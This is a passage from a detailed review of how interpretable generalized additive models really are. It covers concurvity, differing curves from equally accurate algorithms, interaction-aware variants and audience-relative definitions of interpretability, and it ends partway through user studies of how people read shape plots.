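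A curve can also slope the wrong way. In an example from Clark and colleagues' slides, an explanation of a diabetes model appears to show that a high body mass index lowers the risk. This could happen if the model also includes blood sugar, and both diabetes and obesity raise it. Among people with the same high reading, those who are obese would then be somewhat less likely to have diabetes, because obesity could explain the reading. The slides describe a method by Martin and Haufe that accounts for the causal relations among the inputs. With this method, a high index raises the risk, as expected. But someone has to supply those relations, because the fitted curves don't contain them.

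### Inputs that overlap

Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and the outcome equals that value. A model can assign the whole effect to the first curve, assign half to each, or give the first curve a slope of 3 and the second a slope of −2. All three models make the same predictions, but the curves in the last one appear to show two strong, opposing effects.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues, 2023) defines perfect concurvity as the existence of functions of the inputs, not all zero, that add up with a constant to zero for every case in the data. Adding these functions to the model's curves changes the plots but not the predictions. Real inputs rarely overlap perfectly, but strong overlap still makes the curves unstable. Medical records contain many strongly overlapping inputs, and researchers who tested doctors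 on GAM plots noted overlapping curves for coma scores.

Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models from 40 random starting points on data in which only the first of two inputs affected the outcome. The models used the right one when the inputs were independent, but used both when the inputs were identical. Checking inputs for linear correlation is not enough to rule this problem out. In a second experiment, one input was the absolute value of the other, so the two had no linear correlation, but the contributions the model learned from them had a correlation of 0.92.

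Their remedy is a training penalty equal to a constant λ times the average absolute correlation between pairs of contributions. In the second experiment, this brought the correlation down to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. It also cleaned up a forecasting model whose daily and weekly curves contained rapid wiggles that cancelled each other out. But when two inputs were identical, the penalty made the model use only one of them, and it could be either. The plots are then easier to read, but they make one input look important and the other irrelevant even though the data cannot separate them. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) discusses several similar ambiguities and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable.

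### Equally accurate models with different curves

The choice of algorithm also affects how a GAM divides an effect among its inputs. Chang and colleagues compared GAM algorithms on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the four best differed by less than 0.002, but their curves often differed much more.

On the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, a GAM built from splines showed a strong effect of race on reoffending. A variant of the EBM showed almost none. Its AUC was 0.745, against 0.743 for the splines. This variant takes only greedy steps, always picking the input that reduces the error most. Inputs with modest effects may then get almost no curve, because stronger inputs that are correlated with them have already absorbed the effect. Chang and colleagues warn that a reader could wrongly conclude that the data contain no racial bias. (The result may not carry over to recent releases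 of InterpretML, which take greedy steps only some of the time.)

The greedy variant also tended to predict less well for small groups. On income data from the 1994 American census, its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". The pattern was less clear in the COMPAS data, where the loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants, of whom there were only 31, but 2% lower for the 11 Native Americans.

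The algorithms also handled sudden jumps differently. Tree-based GAMs and FLAM, a method that tends to produce flat curves with few steps, captured the drop at a PF ratio of 332. Splines could not represent it and distorted the curve between 300 and 600. Only the tree-based models showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

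A further experiment makes this explanation less certain. The researchers generated artificial outcomes for the real patients from GAMs with known curves, then checked how well each algorithm recovered those curves. Algorithms tended to do best on curves like the ones they produce themselves. Even when the true blood pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A dip at a treatment threshold may therefore come partly from the algorithm, and a reader needs other evidence, such as treatment records, to tell whether it reflects treatment.

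Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall. Some of them helped to develop the EBM, but it did not score best on every measure in their tests. In the worst case across the kinds of artificial data, FLAM and a GAM made with XGBoost recovered the true curves best, scoring 54 and 52 out of 100. The EBM scored 38 and splines 35.

Even with a single algorithm, many GAMs can fit the data almost equally well. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied all the GAMs of one type whose loss is close to the lowest possible (within 1% of it in several experiments), a collection called a Rashomon set. These GAMs consist of steps, so each model can be written as a list of step heights, and the good models form a region in the space of all such lists. They approximated this region with an ellipsoid, from which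 a computer can quickly sample models.

They used this method to examine the dip near 330 in the PF ratio curve. Of 10,000 models drawn from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump there, while some of the others jumped upward. The interval contained only 0.012% of the patients, or about three people, so even a huge change in the curve there barely affected the loss. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' account, in which many patients share the value 332, and the two papers may not be describing the same part of the curve. The count means that the data, together with the penalties used in fitting, don't settle whether the dip is real, not that there is a 70% chance that it is.

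Some conclusions hold across the whole set of good models. On a diabetes dataset, Zhong and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance that each input has in any good model, and glucose ranked first throughout. A user can also ask for a particular curve, such as one that never rises, and the program finds the closest match among the good models. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a blood pressure curve without a jump at 60, no good model matched exactly, and the closest kept a small jump. The program can therefore show whether an expert's edit is compatible with the data, which GAM Changer, the editing program described earlier, cannot do. But a person can't study thousands of sets of curves, and Zhong and colleagues leave the design of a suitable display to future work.

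### Effects that a single curve averages away

If the effect of one input depends on another, the curve in a GAM without interactions shows only an average effect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with hourly bicycle rentals. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they have one broad peak around midday. A GAM without interactions merges the two patterns into a single curve that fits neither kind of day.

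Averaging can even hide an effect completely. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the outcome is x₁² + log|x₂| · sin(πx₃/2), where each input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The sine is negative as often as positive, so the effect of x₂ cancels out on average. The GAM's curve for x₂ is nearly flat, although x₂ strongly affects the outcome in most individual cases.

Heat maps can show the joint effects of two inputs, but they make the single curves harder to interpret. A modeler can move any function of x₁ from the curve for x₁ into a heat map that includes x₁ without changing any prediction, so the curve's meaning depends on a convention for dividing effects between the curve and the heat map. To see the full effect of one input, a reader has to combine its curve with every heat map that includes it. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day had one curve and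 seven heat maps.

The paper's alternative, a Conditionally Additive Local Model (CALM), can give an input several curves (up to four by default), each with a simple condition for when it applies. In the bicycle model, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the first adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the second subtracts 122. To find the conditions, the training program first fits a black-box model, then searches for yes/no splits that make each input's effect as uniform as possible within each group. It keeps only the splits that noticeably improve an additive imitation of the black box, then fits the curves to the data.

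| Model | Typical error (rentals) | Where a reader finds the effect of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 100.2 | One curve |
| CALM, default settings | 62.4 | Four curves with marked jumps |
| GA2M | 54.8 | One curve and seven heat maps |
| XGBoost | 39.4 | No exact plot |

The marked jumps are the main difficulty for the reader. In the simpler version with two curves for the hour, the temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 and another from 7 onwards. Moving from 6 to 7 o'clock therefore also changes the contributions of other inputs, and the plot for the hour cannot show this change exactly. A dotted line marks where it occurs, and an arrow shows whether it is upward, downward or variable. Here the hidden change adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other inputs. A reader who overlooks the line will misjudge the effect of moving from 6 to 7, which cannot happen with a plain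 GAM.

Across 24 datasets, CALM was more accurate than an EBM without interactions on 11 and about level on 13. It was more accurate than an EBM with interactions on one, level on 12 and less accurate on 11. CALM added about eight curves to the plain model, while the EBM added 14 or 15 heat maps. The conditions were fairly stable. When CALM's developers refitted it on five overlapping portions of each dataset, 71% of the inputs kept the same structure every time.

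They also asked 25 people, about half of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, to answer questions about the bicycle model. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with a GA2M's curve and heat maps. This suggests that curves are easier to read than heat maps, but the comparison used only two questions, and participants saw CALM first and had a practice round only for CALM. Even with CALM, only 40% answered the harder question correctly, compared with 12% with the GA2M.

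*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) relaxes additivity further. Its model has several small neural networks, called experts, for each input, and each expert produces its own curve. Another component, the gate, uses all the inputs to set each expert's weight. The plot shows a band between the highest and lowest expert curves instead of a single line. For California house prices, the band is wide between longitudes −120 and −119 because coastal and inland houses at the same longitude sell for very different amounts.

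A penalty controls how much the experts can differ. On the housing data, a strong penalty made the model fully additive, with a typical error of 0.582. With the recommended weak penalty, the error was 0.451, close to XGBoost's 0.443. But then, on average across the inputs, only 56% of the variation in an input's contribution came from its own value, and the rest came from the other inputs.

Xiong and colleagues call the explanations exact, and each prediction is the sum of one number per input. But the plots show only a range for each number, and the number for a particular house depends on the gate, which isn't plotted, so a reader can no longer reproduce a prediction from the plots alone. A reader can still do this with CALM's plots by checking each condition and picking the right curve.

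### Whether post-hoc explanations avoid these problems

Post-hoc explanations of black-box models have similar faults, so none of this favours using them instead. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) demonstrates this for suppressors. Its example has two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the outcome depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. LIME, a version of SHAP and gradient-based methods all describe how the classifier behaves near one case by giving each input a weight. The weight for x₃ is proportional to s₁ − s₂, so it is almost never zero, although x₃ is pure noise.

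A GA2M would do no better here, because the product expands to x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − x₃². The model would show this as three heat maps and a curve, with x₃ in three of the four terms. The paper's remedy, PatternLocal, adapts the activation pattern to explain single cases, which gives x₃ an importance of zero.

Common tests of explanations do not help identify suppressors. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy falls. Pixel flipping removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and tracks how the model's output changes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* shows that both assign importance to suppressors. The model does rely on these inputs, so an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead a reader about which inputs carry information on the outcome.

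Interactions also cause trouble for post-hoc methods, many of which summarise a black box with one curve per input. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared four such methods in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* and found that they represent the black box's interactions differently, so a reader may get different curves for the same model depending on the method. Unless some of its inputs overlap perfectly, a trained GAM without interactions has only one set of curves, apart from their heights.

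## Does interpretability belong to the model or to its reader?

A trained GAM has one set of curves, but its readers can range from the engineer who fitted it to a patient who has never heard of log-odds. Some researchers conclude from this that no model is interpretable in itself. Their reasoning, the audience argument, has four steps.

1. A model is interpretable only if somebody can understand it.
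2. Whether a person understands a model depends on what they know, how much time they have and what they are trying to do.
3. The people who deal with one model differ in all of these respects.
4. The statement "this model is interpretable" is therefore incomplete until it names a reader and a task.

If the argument is right, the exactness of a GAM's plots cannot settle whether the model is interpretable.

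### Definitions that include a reader

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". The paper also gives a reason for wanting interpretability, which is that people need to understand a model when the formal problem it solves leaves out something that matters. A clinical system might optimize cholesterol control but ignore whether patients will keep taking the treatment. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model shows a similar gap, because the model predicted deaths accurately but the hospitals wanted to know who could safely go home. Somebody has to notice such gaps, and exact graphs help with this only if people can understand them.

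Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest more tentatively that understanding depends on knowledge, time and task, which they present as hypotheses for researchers to test. A doctor at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend hours on one. Someone deciding a single case needs the reasons for that case, while someone looking for bias needs the general pattern. Expertise changes what counts as one piece of information. A clinician already groups autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, but a lay reader might not. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know. If so, the model with the fewest curves is not always the most interpretable.

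In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define explainability relative to a given audience. They argue that the audience determines both which details count as an explanation and whether those details make anything clear.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) treats transparency as a property of the model and interpretability as dependent on the reader. Transparency is how much a system reveals about its internal workings and training data. Interpretability is how far a person understands and can use that information, along with any explanations the system gives. By these definitions, a model is equally transparent to two doctors looking at the same shape plot, but it may be interpretable to only one of them.

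### Three levels of evaluation

If interpretability depends on people, researchers have to test it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, shown here with invented examples for a GAM.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts doing the real task, or part of it | Doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit, with and without the plots |
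| Human-grounded | People, often without special training, doing a simplified task | Volunteers work out the model's prediction from its curves |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the curves and heat maps |

Application-grounded tests give the best evidence but cost the most, because they take up experts' time. Human-grounded tests can ask people to choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Counting curves is easier than testing people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such substitutes most appropriate once tests on people have shown that the type of model is interpretable.

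Researchers often skip that stage, declaring a type of model interpretable and then looking for the most accurate model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite several examples, including the 2012 paper by Lou, Caruana and Gehrke that helped to revive GAMs. They find the intuition behind this approach reasonable, but point out that it leaves basic questions open, such as whether all models of an approved type are equally interpretable. The question matters for GAMs because a model with three curves and a model with 4,456 terms can both be GAMs.

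As evidence, they would like a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. A GAM would have a column of results, one for each task, rather than a single score. They admit that filling the table would take a lot of resources, because each cell requires a test in a real application.

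Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, go further and treat interpretability as a latent property, which researchers cannot measure directly and can only infer from its effects. A designer can change the number of inputs, the interface, or whether the model's workings are visible. Researchers can then measure whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice when they should, and catch its mistakes. On this view, users' behaviour, rather than the modeller's intuition, determines whether a model is interpretable.

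Their experiments showed every participant the same predictions and varied only how the model was presented. Visible workings and few inputs helped people predict the model's output, but in some experiments visible workings made them worse at catching its large errors. The participants were lay people estimating apartment prices, so the result may not carry over to doctors. It does show that interpretability can depend on the task even for one group of readers, so calling a model "interpretable to lay people" leaves unclear whether they can predict its output or catch its errors.

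### Roles and their limits

Tomsett and colleagues try to define the audience more precisely by listing six roles. Creators build or own the system, operators enter data and receive the output, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people the decision affects. Data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles.

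In their medical example, doctors operate a program that suggests diagnoses or treatments, and the patient is the decision-subject. The researchers consider it debatable whether the doctor or the patient is the executor. The doctor acts on the program's advice and would answer for it to a regulator, but the patient ultimately accepts or refuses the treatment. If the patient is too young or too ill to decide, the executor may be a parent or another representative.

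Each role has different needs. Creators need to see how the system works so they can improve it. Examiners need to see this too, and may also have to reconstruct the explanation someone received when the decision was made. According to Tomsett and colleagues, an executor who does not operate the system gains little from seeing inside it and mainly needs reasons for its output. These needs can conflict. For example, an applicant who understands a lender's model can use that knowledge to get a better score without becoming a safer borrower.

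Roles are only a rough guide to what a reader can understand. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based frameworks for treating roles as fairly static and for mixing up expertise with needs. Developers are usually the most expert in machine learning and also need to inspect single cases and inputs. An auditor might want the same detail without having the same expertise. Someone going by job title would give the auditor a simplified summary, but it might be better to provide the full detail and help the auditor read it.

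Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, reached a related conclusion by studying how people in industry work with models. They distinguish builders, breakers (who look for faults) and consumers. What counts as interpretable depends on a person's role in the organisation, and the groups negotiate it as they plan, build and introduce the model. This supports the claim that readers differ, but it also means that readers rarely have to interpret a model alone. A doctor may understand far more if they can ask the modeller what a step in a curve means than if they have only a printout.

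### Whether a GAM needs explaining

The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seems to contradict its own definition on GAMs. Its table comparing model types lists post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for GAMs and for linear and logistic regression. But according to the section on regression, linear and logistic models may require post-hoc techniques, mainly visualisation, when the audience is not expert.

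A logistic regression is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. Readers who need help with straight lines will also need help with curves, so the entry for GAMs cannot be correct for every audience.

Part of the conflict comes from wording. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count visualisation among the post-hoc techniques, so a shape plot might qualify as one, although it is exact. The table also has no column for the reader. Its entry makes sense if it means that nobody needs a second, approximate model to find out what a GAM computes. The warning about regression concerns whether a particular person can follow the calculation once it is visible. Both statements can then be true, but a developer who reads only the table could easily conclude that nobody needs a GAM explained.

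Their section on GAMs does not remove this risk. They call the structure easily interpretable and say that people in finance, energy and healthcare find GAMs understandable enough to use with confidence. Confidence is weak evidence of understanding, since people can confidently misread a curve. They also concede that a link function or interactions can affect how far a person can follow the model, and most of the medical models that researchers recommend have at least one of these.

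### What belongs to the model

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, approaches interpretability from the model's side. He asks what it takes to grasp the function that a model computes, and leaves aside whether the model is right about the world. He argues that people grasp a GAM by first seeing from its formula that each input contributes separately, and then examining the curves one at a time.

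Räz identifies four things that affect how interpretable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of a single input can be, and how complex the interactions are. None of these involves the reader. One model can be more interpretable than another in one of these respects and less in a different one. For example, MARS, a regression method that builds its functions from straight segments, has simpler pieces than a typical GAM, but it can also multiply inputs together, which allows more complex interactions. Räz therefore doubts that every model can have a single degree of interpretability, though he thinks one can say clearly what people understand about a particular model.

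Räz's account still implies a reader, because he explains interpretability as a degree of understanding, and understanding requires someone who grasps the model. He denies that grasping is just a private feeling. People can teach it, acquire it and test for it in others, for example by asking how the output changes when an input changes, or roughly what the model will do in a new case.

One objection to the audience argument is that a doctor who cannot read a log-odds axis today might be able to after an hour's lesson, though the model would not have changed. Perhaps the model was interpretable all along, and the doctor only lacked the training to read it. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid even if a beginner cannot follow it. Räz compares the ways of interpreting models to proofs, which use many different methods but are comparatively easy to check.

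But a beginner may not understand a valid proof, and a hospital needs its doctors to understand the model, not just to be able to learn how. A reader's knowledge can change, as the objection holds, but that doesn't make the knowledge irrelevant. Training also doesn't give doctors more time at the bedside.

Another objection is that defining interpretability relative to a reader explains too little. A reader with enough skill and patience could trace every multiplication in a neural network. If every model is interpretable to some imaginable reader, calling a GAM interpretable to someone does not distinguish it from a black box.

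For a given reader with a given amount of time, a generalized additive model is easier to interpret than a large neural network. Someone who has learned to read one shape plot can read all 46 curves in the pneumonia model, and can find what any one of them adds to a patient's score within a few minutes. No comparable lesson makes a large network's weights readable that quickly. The model's form determines how much skill and time a task requires, but whether someone can do the task also depends on their skill and on how much time the setting allows.

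Computer scientists can define interpretability without a reader by measuring the computation needed to answer a question about a model. Bassan and colleagues call one type of model more computationally interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question for the first type belongs to a strictly easier class of problems. The results change depending on the question.

When the inputs to a GAM made of splines vary continuously, it is easy to compute whether a given input can ever change the model's yes/no answer. Each continuous curve passes through every height between its lowest and highest points, so the possible totals form an unbroken range. The computation is hard when the inputs take separate values, which leave gaps in that range. For most of the other questions, binning the inputs can instead make the computation easier. Differences between people are therefore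 not the only reason to name a task.

### Interpretable but not transparent

A GAM's form means it can always be plotted, but its owner decides who sees the plots. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) consider a lender that gives applicants reasons for each refusal but wants to keep its model secret. A competitor could submit many invented applications and use the decisions and reasons to train a copy. They warn that companies unable to protect interpretable models may choose black boxes instead.

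The method applies to models made of rules, and the paper notes that GAMs with few terms and stepped curves can be converted to this form. Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. A 19-year-old applicant who earns 4,000 could receive the explanation "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". This is true, because the model refuses everyone in that group, but it conceals that older applicants with the same income are also refused. A program chooses the extra conditions by searching for a short explanation that covers as few people in the training data as possible.

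Zhong and colleagues call such an explanation faithful because it contains every condition of a rule the model used, though they would add a notice that other reasons may exist. Even with that notice, the applicant could reasonably conclude that age mattered, apply again at 21, and be refused on the same income. The explanation gives a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should change. Whether it makes the model interpretable again depends on the task.

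The distinction between transparency and interpretability is still useful. If a hospital kept its GAM's curves secret but gave doctors the exact contributions for each patient, the model could be interpretable case by case without being transparent. Conversely, publishing all 4,456 terms of the readmission model would make it transparent, but no reader could understand the model as a whole.

### One model, four readers

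In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) judges opacity in medicine by whether it obstructs a purpose. Most clinicians cannot explain how an ultrasound machine works, yet they practise medicine reasonably well without that knowledge. Grote identifies two purposes that a model's opacity can obstruct: ensuring that the model works outside its training data, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. The same GAM can serve one of these purposes but not the other, depending on who reads it.

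A developer preparing the model for a new hospital has the first purpose and needs to see all the curves. Developers can use the plots to find faults such as missing heart rates recorded as zero, so the GAM is interpretable to them for that task. But they may not know that a fall in risk above a creatinine level of 5 makes little medical sense, and could mistake it for an ordinary bend in the curve.

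A doctor who validates the model before use has the medical knowledge to question that fall, but first has to see it in the plot and understand what the vertical axis measures. The doctor may have hours to spend and a modeller to consult, as the physicians did when they edited the pneumonia and sepsis models. In Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, a doctor who checks the model for a regulator is an examiner and one who works with the company is a creator, but both have to compare the same curves with what they know about patients.

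At the bedside, a doctor has one patient and perhaps a few minutes. For the invented 78-year-old patient, the doctor needs the three contributions and the predicted risk of 18.2%, and hardly needs the rest of the age curve. Grote argues that it is difficult to decide whether to act on a prediction or override it without knowing whether the basis for the prediction agrees with medical knowledge. He adds that time pressure and mental load matter when judging any remedy for opacity. A doctor who used the model's plots to validate it last month might therefore find them of little use on a busy ward.

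The patient has different questions, such as how serious a risk of 18.2% is and whether treatment can lower it. The contribution of +1.0 for age is exact, but the patient can't change their age. Grote opposes giving patients explanations of the model's output to interpret for themselves, because he thinks charts and statistical summaries burden them too much. He would have the clinician explain in general terms how the model works, or include that explanation in a consent form. What a patient learns about the GAM then depends largely on how well the clinician understands it.

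## How well people read shape plots and log-odds

To read a patient's risk from a shape plot, a reader has to find the right height on the curve and then work out how that height affects the probability. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately, on online volunteers and professional model builders. These studies indicate which parts of the task are hard even for people who are good with graphs or models, but none set out to test clinicians.

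### Counting the bends in a curve

Psychologists who study graphs have found that a line graph takes longer to understand the more often its trend changes. People see a stretch that keeps rising or keeps falling as one piece, and each reversal starts a new piece. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, call these pieces visual chunks. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They used chunks to estimate the cognitive load of a whole GAM, meaning the mental effort it takes to read:

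load ∝ C + αL + βB

C is the total number of chunks across all curved graphs, L is the number of straight-line graphs, and B is the number of bars. Each bar takes the place of one input's straight-line graph. It is more compact, and its length gives the slope. Inputs left out of the display add nothing to the load.

Abdul and colleagues estimated α and β by timing 305 people as each studied one of 27 displays of a model of Boston house prices. The participants knew the display would disappear before the questions began. A straight-line graph added as much to the logarithm of reading time as 1.83 chunks of a curve, and a bar added about two-thirds as much as a straight-line graph. The researchers suggest that people take in several chunks of a curve at once.

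These timings support counting chunks less well than they seem to. In the fitted equation, each extra curved graph lengthened the reading time, but for a given number of graphs, extra chunks slightly shortened it. Most of the curves had a similar number of chunks, a little over three, so the effects of more chunks and more graphs are hard to separate in these data.

Abdul and colleagues also wrote a program that simplifies a GAM. It drops the inputs that carry the least information about the outcome, replaces the curves that are closest to straight with straight lines, and smooths the others with the same bending penalty that spline GAMs use. It applies these changes in many combinations, so a developer can pick a model with a suitable balance of accuracy and cognitive load. On the Boston data, some of the simplified models were about as accurate as the full GAM and about as easy to read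 as a sparse linear model, which gives a few inputs one weight each. On some other data, making the display easier to read reduced accuracy. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, though, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full GAM, so the curves made the display harder to read without improving accuracy.

The main experiment compared three displays of the Boston model: a sparse linear model drawn as bars, a simplified GAM with both bars and curves, and the full GAM. The screening left 398 people (the three group sizes in the paper add up to 381), and each saw one display. They studied it, drew the curves or set the bars from memory, and matched inputs to unlabelled graphs. Then they saw the display again and worked out how much the price would change if an input went from one value to another.

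| Task | Sparse linear model | Simplified GAM | Full GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent studying the display | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Reproducing the effects from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Matching inputs to graphs | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Working out a change in price with the display in view | Worst | Middle | Best |

The full GAM was the hardest to memorise but the easiest to use. One participant said some curves "didn't seem much different from random noise" in memory. But with the curve in view, a reader can subtract one height from another, while a bar gives only a slope, which the reader has to multiply by the change in the input. Another participant complained that the bars "relied on me doing a large portion of the math".

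A doctor using a model would normally have the plots on the screen, so the last row of the table matters more for medicine than the memory tests. The participants' impressions are less useful, because they rated all three displays as about equally demanding (5.77 out of 7 on average) and the paper is inconsistent about which one they found easiest to understand.

The experiment also avoided the difficulties typical of medical GAMs. Abdul and colleagues chose numerical outcomes because people find them easier to reason about, so the heights of the curves were amounts of money, not log-odds. The displays had no heat maps or error bars.

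### A formula for the effort of one plot

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked at single plots with a much wider range of shapes. They fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 real datasets, which gave 1,120 plots, and selected 144 ranging from very simple to very jagged. They removed the labels and standardised the axes so that only the shape of the curve could affect the answers. Fifty-seven people recruited online ranked plots by mental effort, compared them in pairs, and rated them from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very, very high). At least 12 people rated each plot.

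The researchers then tested five measurements of a curve to see which best predicted the average rating. The winner was the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs. It accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the ratings, with this formula:

load = 1.724 + 1.377 ln(1 + kinks)

| Kinks | Calculation | Predicted load (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.724 + 1.377 × 0 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.724 + 1.377 × 1.609 | 3.94 |
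| 6 | 1.724 + 1.377 × 1.946 | 4.40 |
| 50 | 1.724 + 1.377 × 3.932 | 7.14 |

The curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks show the same input in three different GAMs. Kruschel and colleagues say a developer should choose between the two simpler GAMs on accuracy, because readers would find their curves about equally demanding, but that the third may be too complex to work with. The predicted load rises logarithmically with the number of kinks, so each additional kink adds less. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56, while going from eleven to twelve adds 0.11.

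In the paired comparisons, the formula agreed with the participant's choice 75.4% of the time, disagreed 15.6% of the time, and otherwise gave a tie. That is close to the best anyone could expect, since the average rating from all the participants agreed with individual choices only 80.3% of the time. Kruschel and colleagues present kinks as a better measure than visual chunks, but chunks accounted for 85.7% of the variation, almost as much as kinks did. By the usual definitions, a curve has one more chunk than it has kinks, so the study is better evidence for Abdul and colleagues' idea than against it. It also fills the gap in their timings, because the number of bends varied a great deal while the number of graphs was always one.

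The formula predicts how hard a plot feels to read, and a preliminary analysis also links this predicted load to errors. Participants misread values more often on plots with a higher predicted load. They looked at one unlabelled curve at a time, so the formula does not cover the effort of combining the 46 curves of the pneumonia model, or the help that a doctor might get from already knowing what a temperature curve should look like.

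A developer who used the formula to choose a model would also have to decide which kinks to keep. A curve that only steps upward has no kinks, so the steps in an EBM's curves count as kinks only if they go both up and down. But neither measure can distinguish a meaningless wiggle from an important dip. The creatinine peak in the intensive care data, for example, is a kink that probably reflects the treatment of the sickest patients. Smoothing it away would make the plot easier to read but hide what a doctor most needs to notice.

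Both studies report results only for people who passed a graph-reading test. Kruschel and colleagues recruited 83 people and gave them five questions about line graphs from a standard test. They excluded the 26 people, nearly a third, who got any wrong. Abdul and colleagues required a score of 80% on a harder test, which included comparing several charts. They kept 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the main survey and 305 of the 1,318 who attempted the timing study, and concluded that most lay users lack the skills to interpret such displays. Some of those who failed may have been careless, as people answering online surveys for small payments sometimes are. The screening does little harm to the comparisons between displays, since every group passed the same test. But nobody knows how the excluded people would have done on the plots themselves, and a hospital can't exclude staff who read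 graphs poorly.

### What data scientists made of the displays

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who build models read the plots correctly. They used the displays in InterpretML (the package that contains the EBM) and SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. Several of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

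The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used the EBM's plots and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as an analyst might do when ages are missing. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the age plot. The drop at a PF ratio of 332 in the intensive care records had the same kind of cause.

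Each participant had a printed tutorial and answered a direct question about age and income. Four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong, although Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Only one noticed that three categories of employer were one category under different names. Participants spotted about 2.5 of six such issues on average, yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One participant using the EBM saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

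The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and displays. They asked participants to say in their own words what each axis represented. For plots of single inputs, the correct answer for the vertical axis is the input's contribution to the prediction.

| Description of the score axis on single-input plots | Share of participants |
|---|---|
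| Accurate | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 7.5% |
| Repeated the axis title | 43% |
| Wrong | 47.6% |

Many of those who were wrong thought the scores were the model's predictions or the recorded outcomes. These figures combine the EBM and SHAP displays, so they don't show how people did with shape plots alone. They may also understate how well people could read the plots, because the EBM's axis was labelled only "Score", and someone who can't define a score may still see that the curve is higher at 45 than at 25. On multiple-choice questions about the displays, the EBM group was more accurate and more confident than the SHAP group, and reported less effort. The underlying models differed but were almost equally accurate, so the displays are the more likely reason.

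For about half of the participants, Kaur and colleagues also rearranged the input names in some displays so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Those participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did. Few people in any group said they were suspicious of the data or the model. Overall, about two-thirds of the participants gave ratings on the favourable side of the scale. Some participants did examine the displays carefully. One who had seen the rearranged EBM display wrote, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

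The survey had no comparison group without displays, so it could not show whether the displays helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues included such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They randomly assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about an income model. The data again contained the spike at 38. Participants in the comparison group had a boosted-tree model, some basic code and links to further tools, and had to make any plots themselves.

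| What the participants had | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 |
| EBM plots | 44% | 3.9 |
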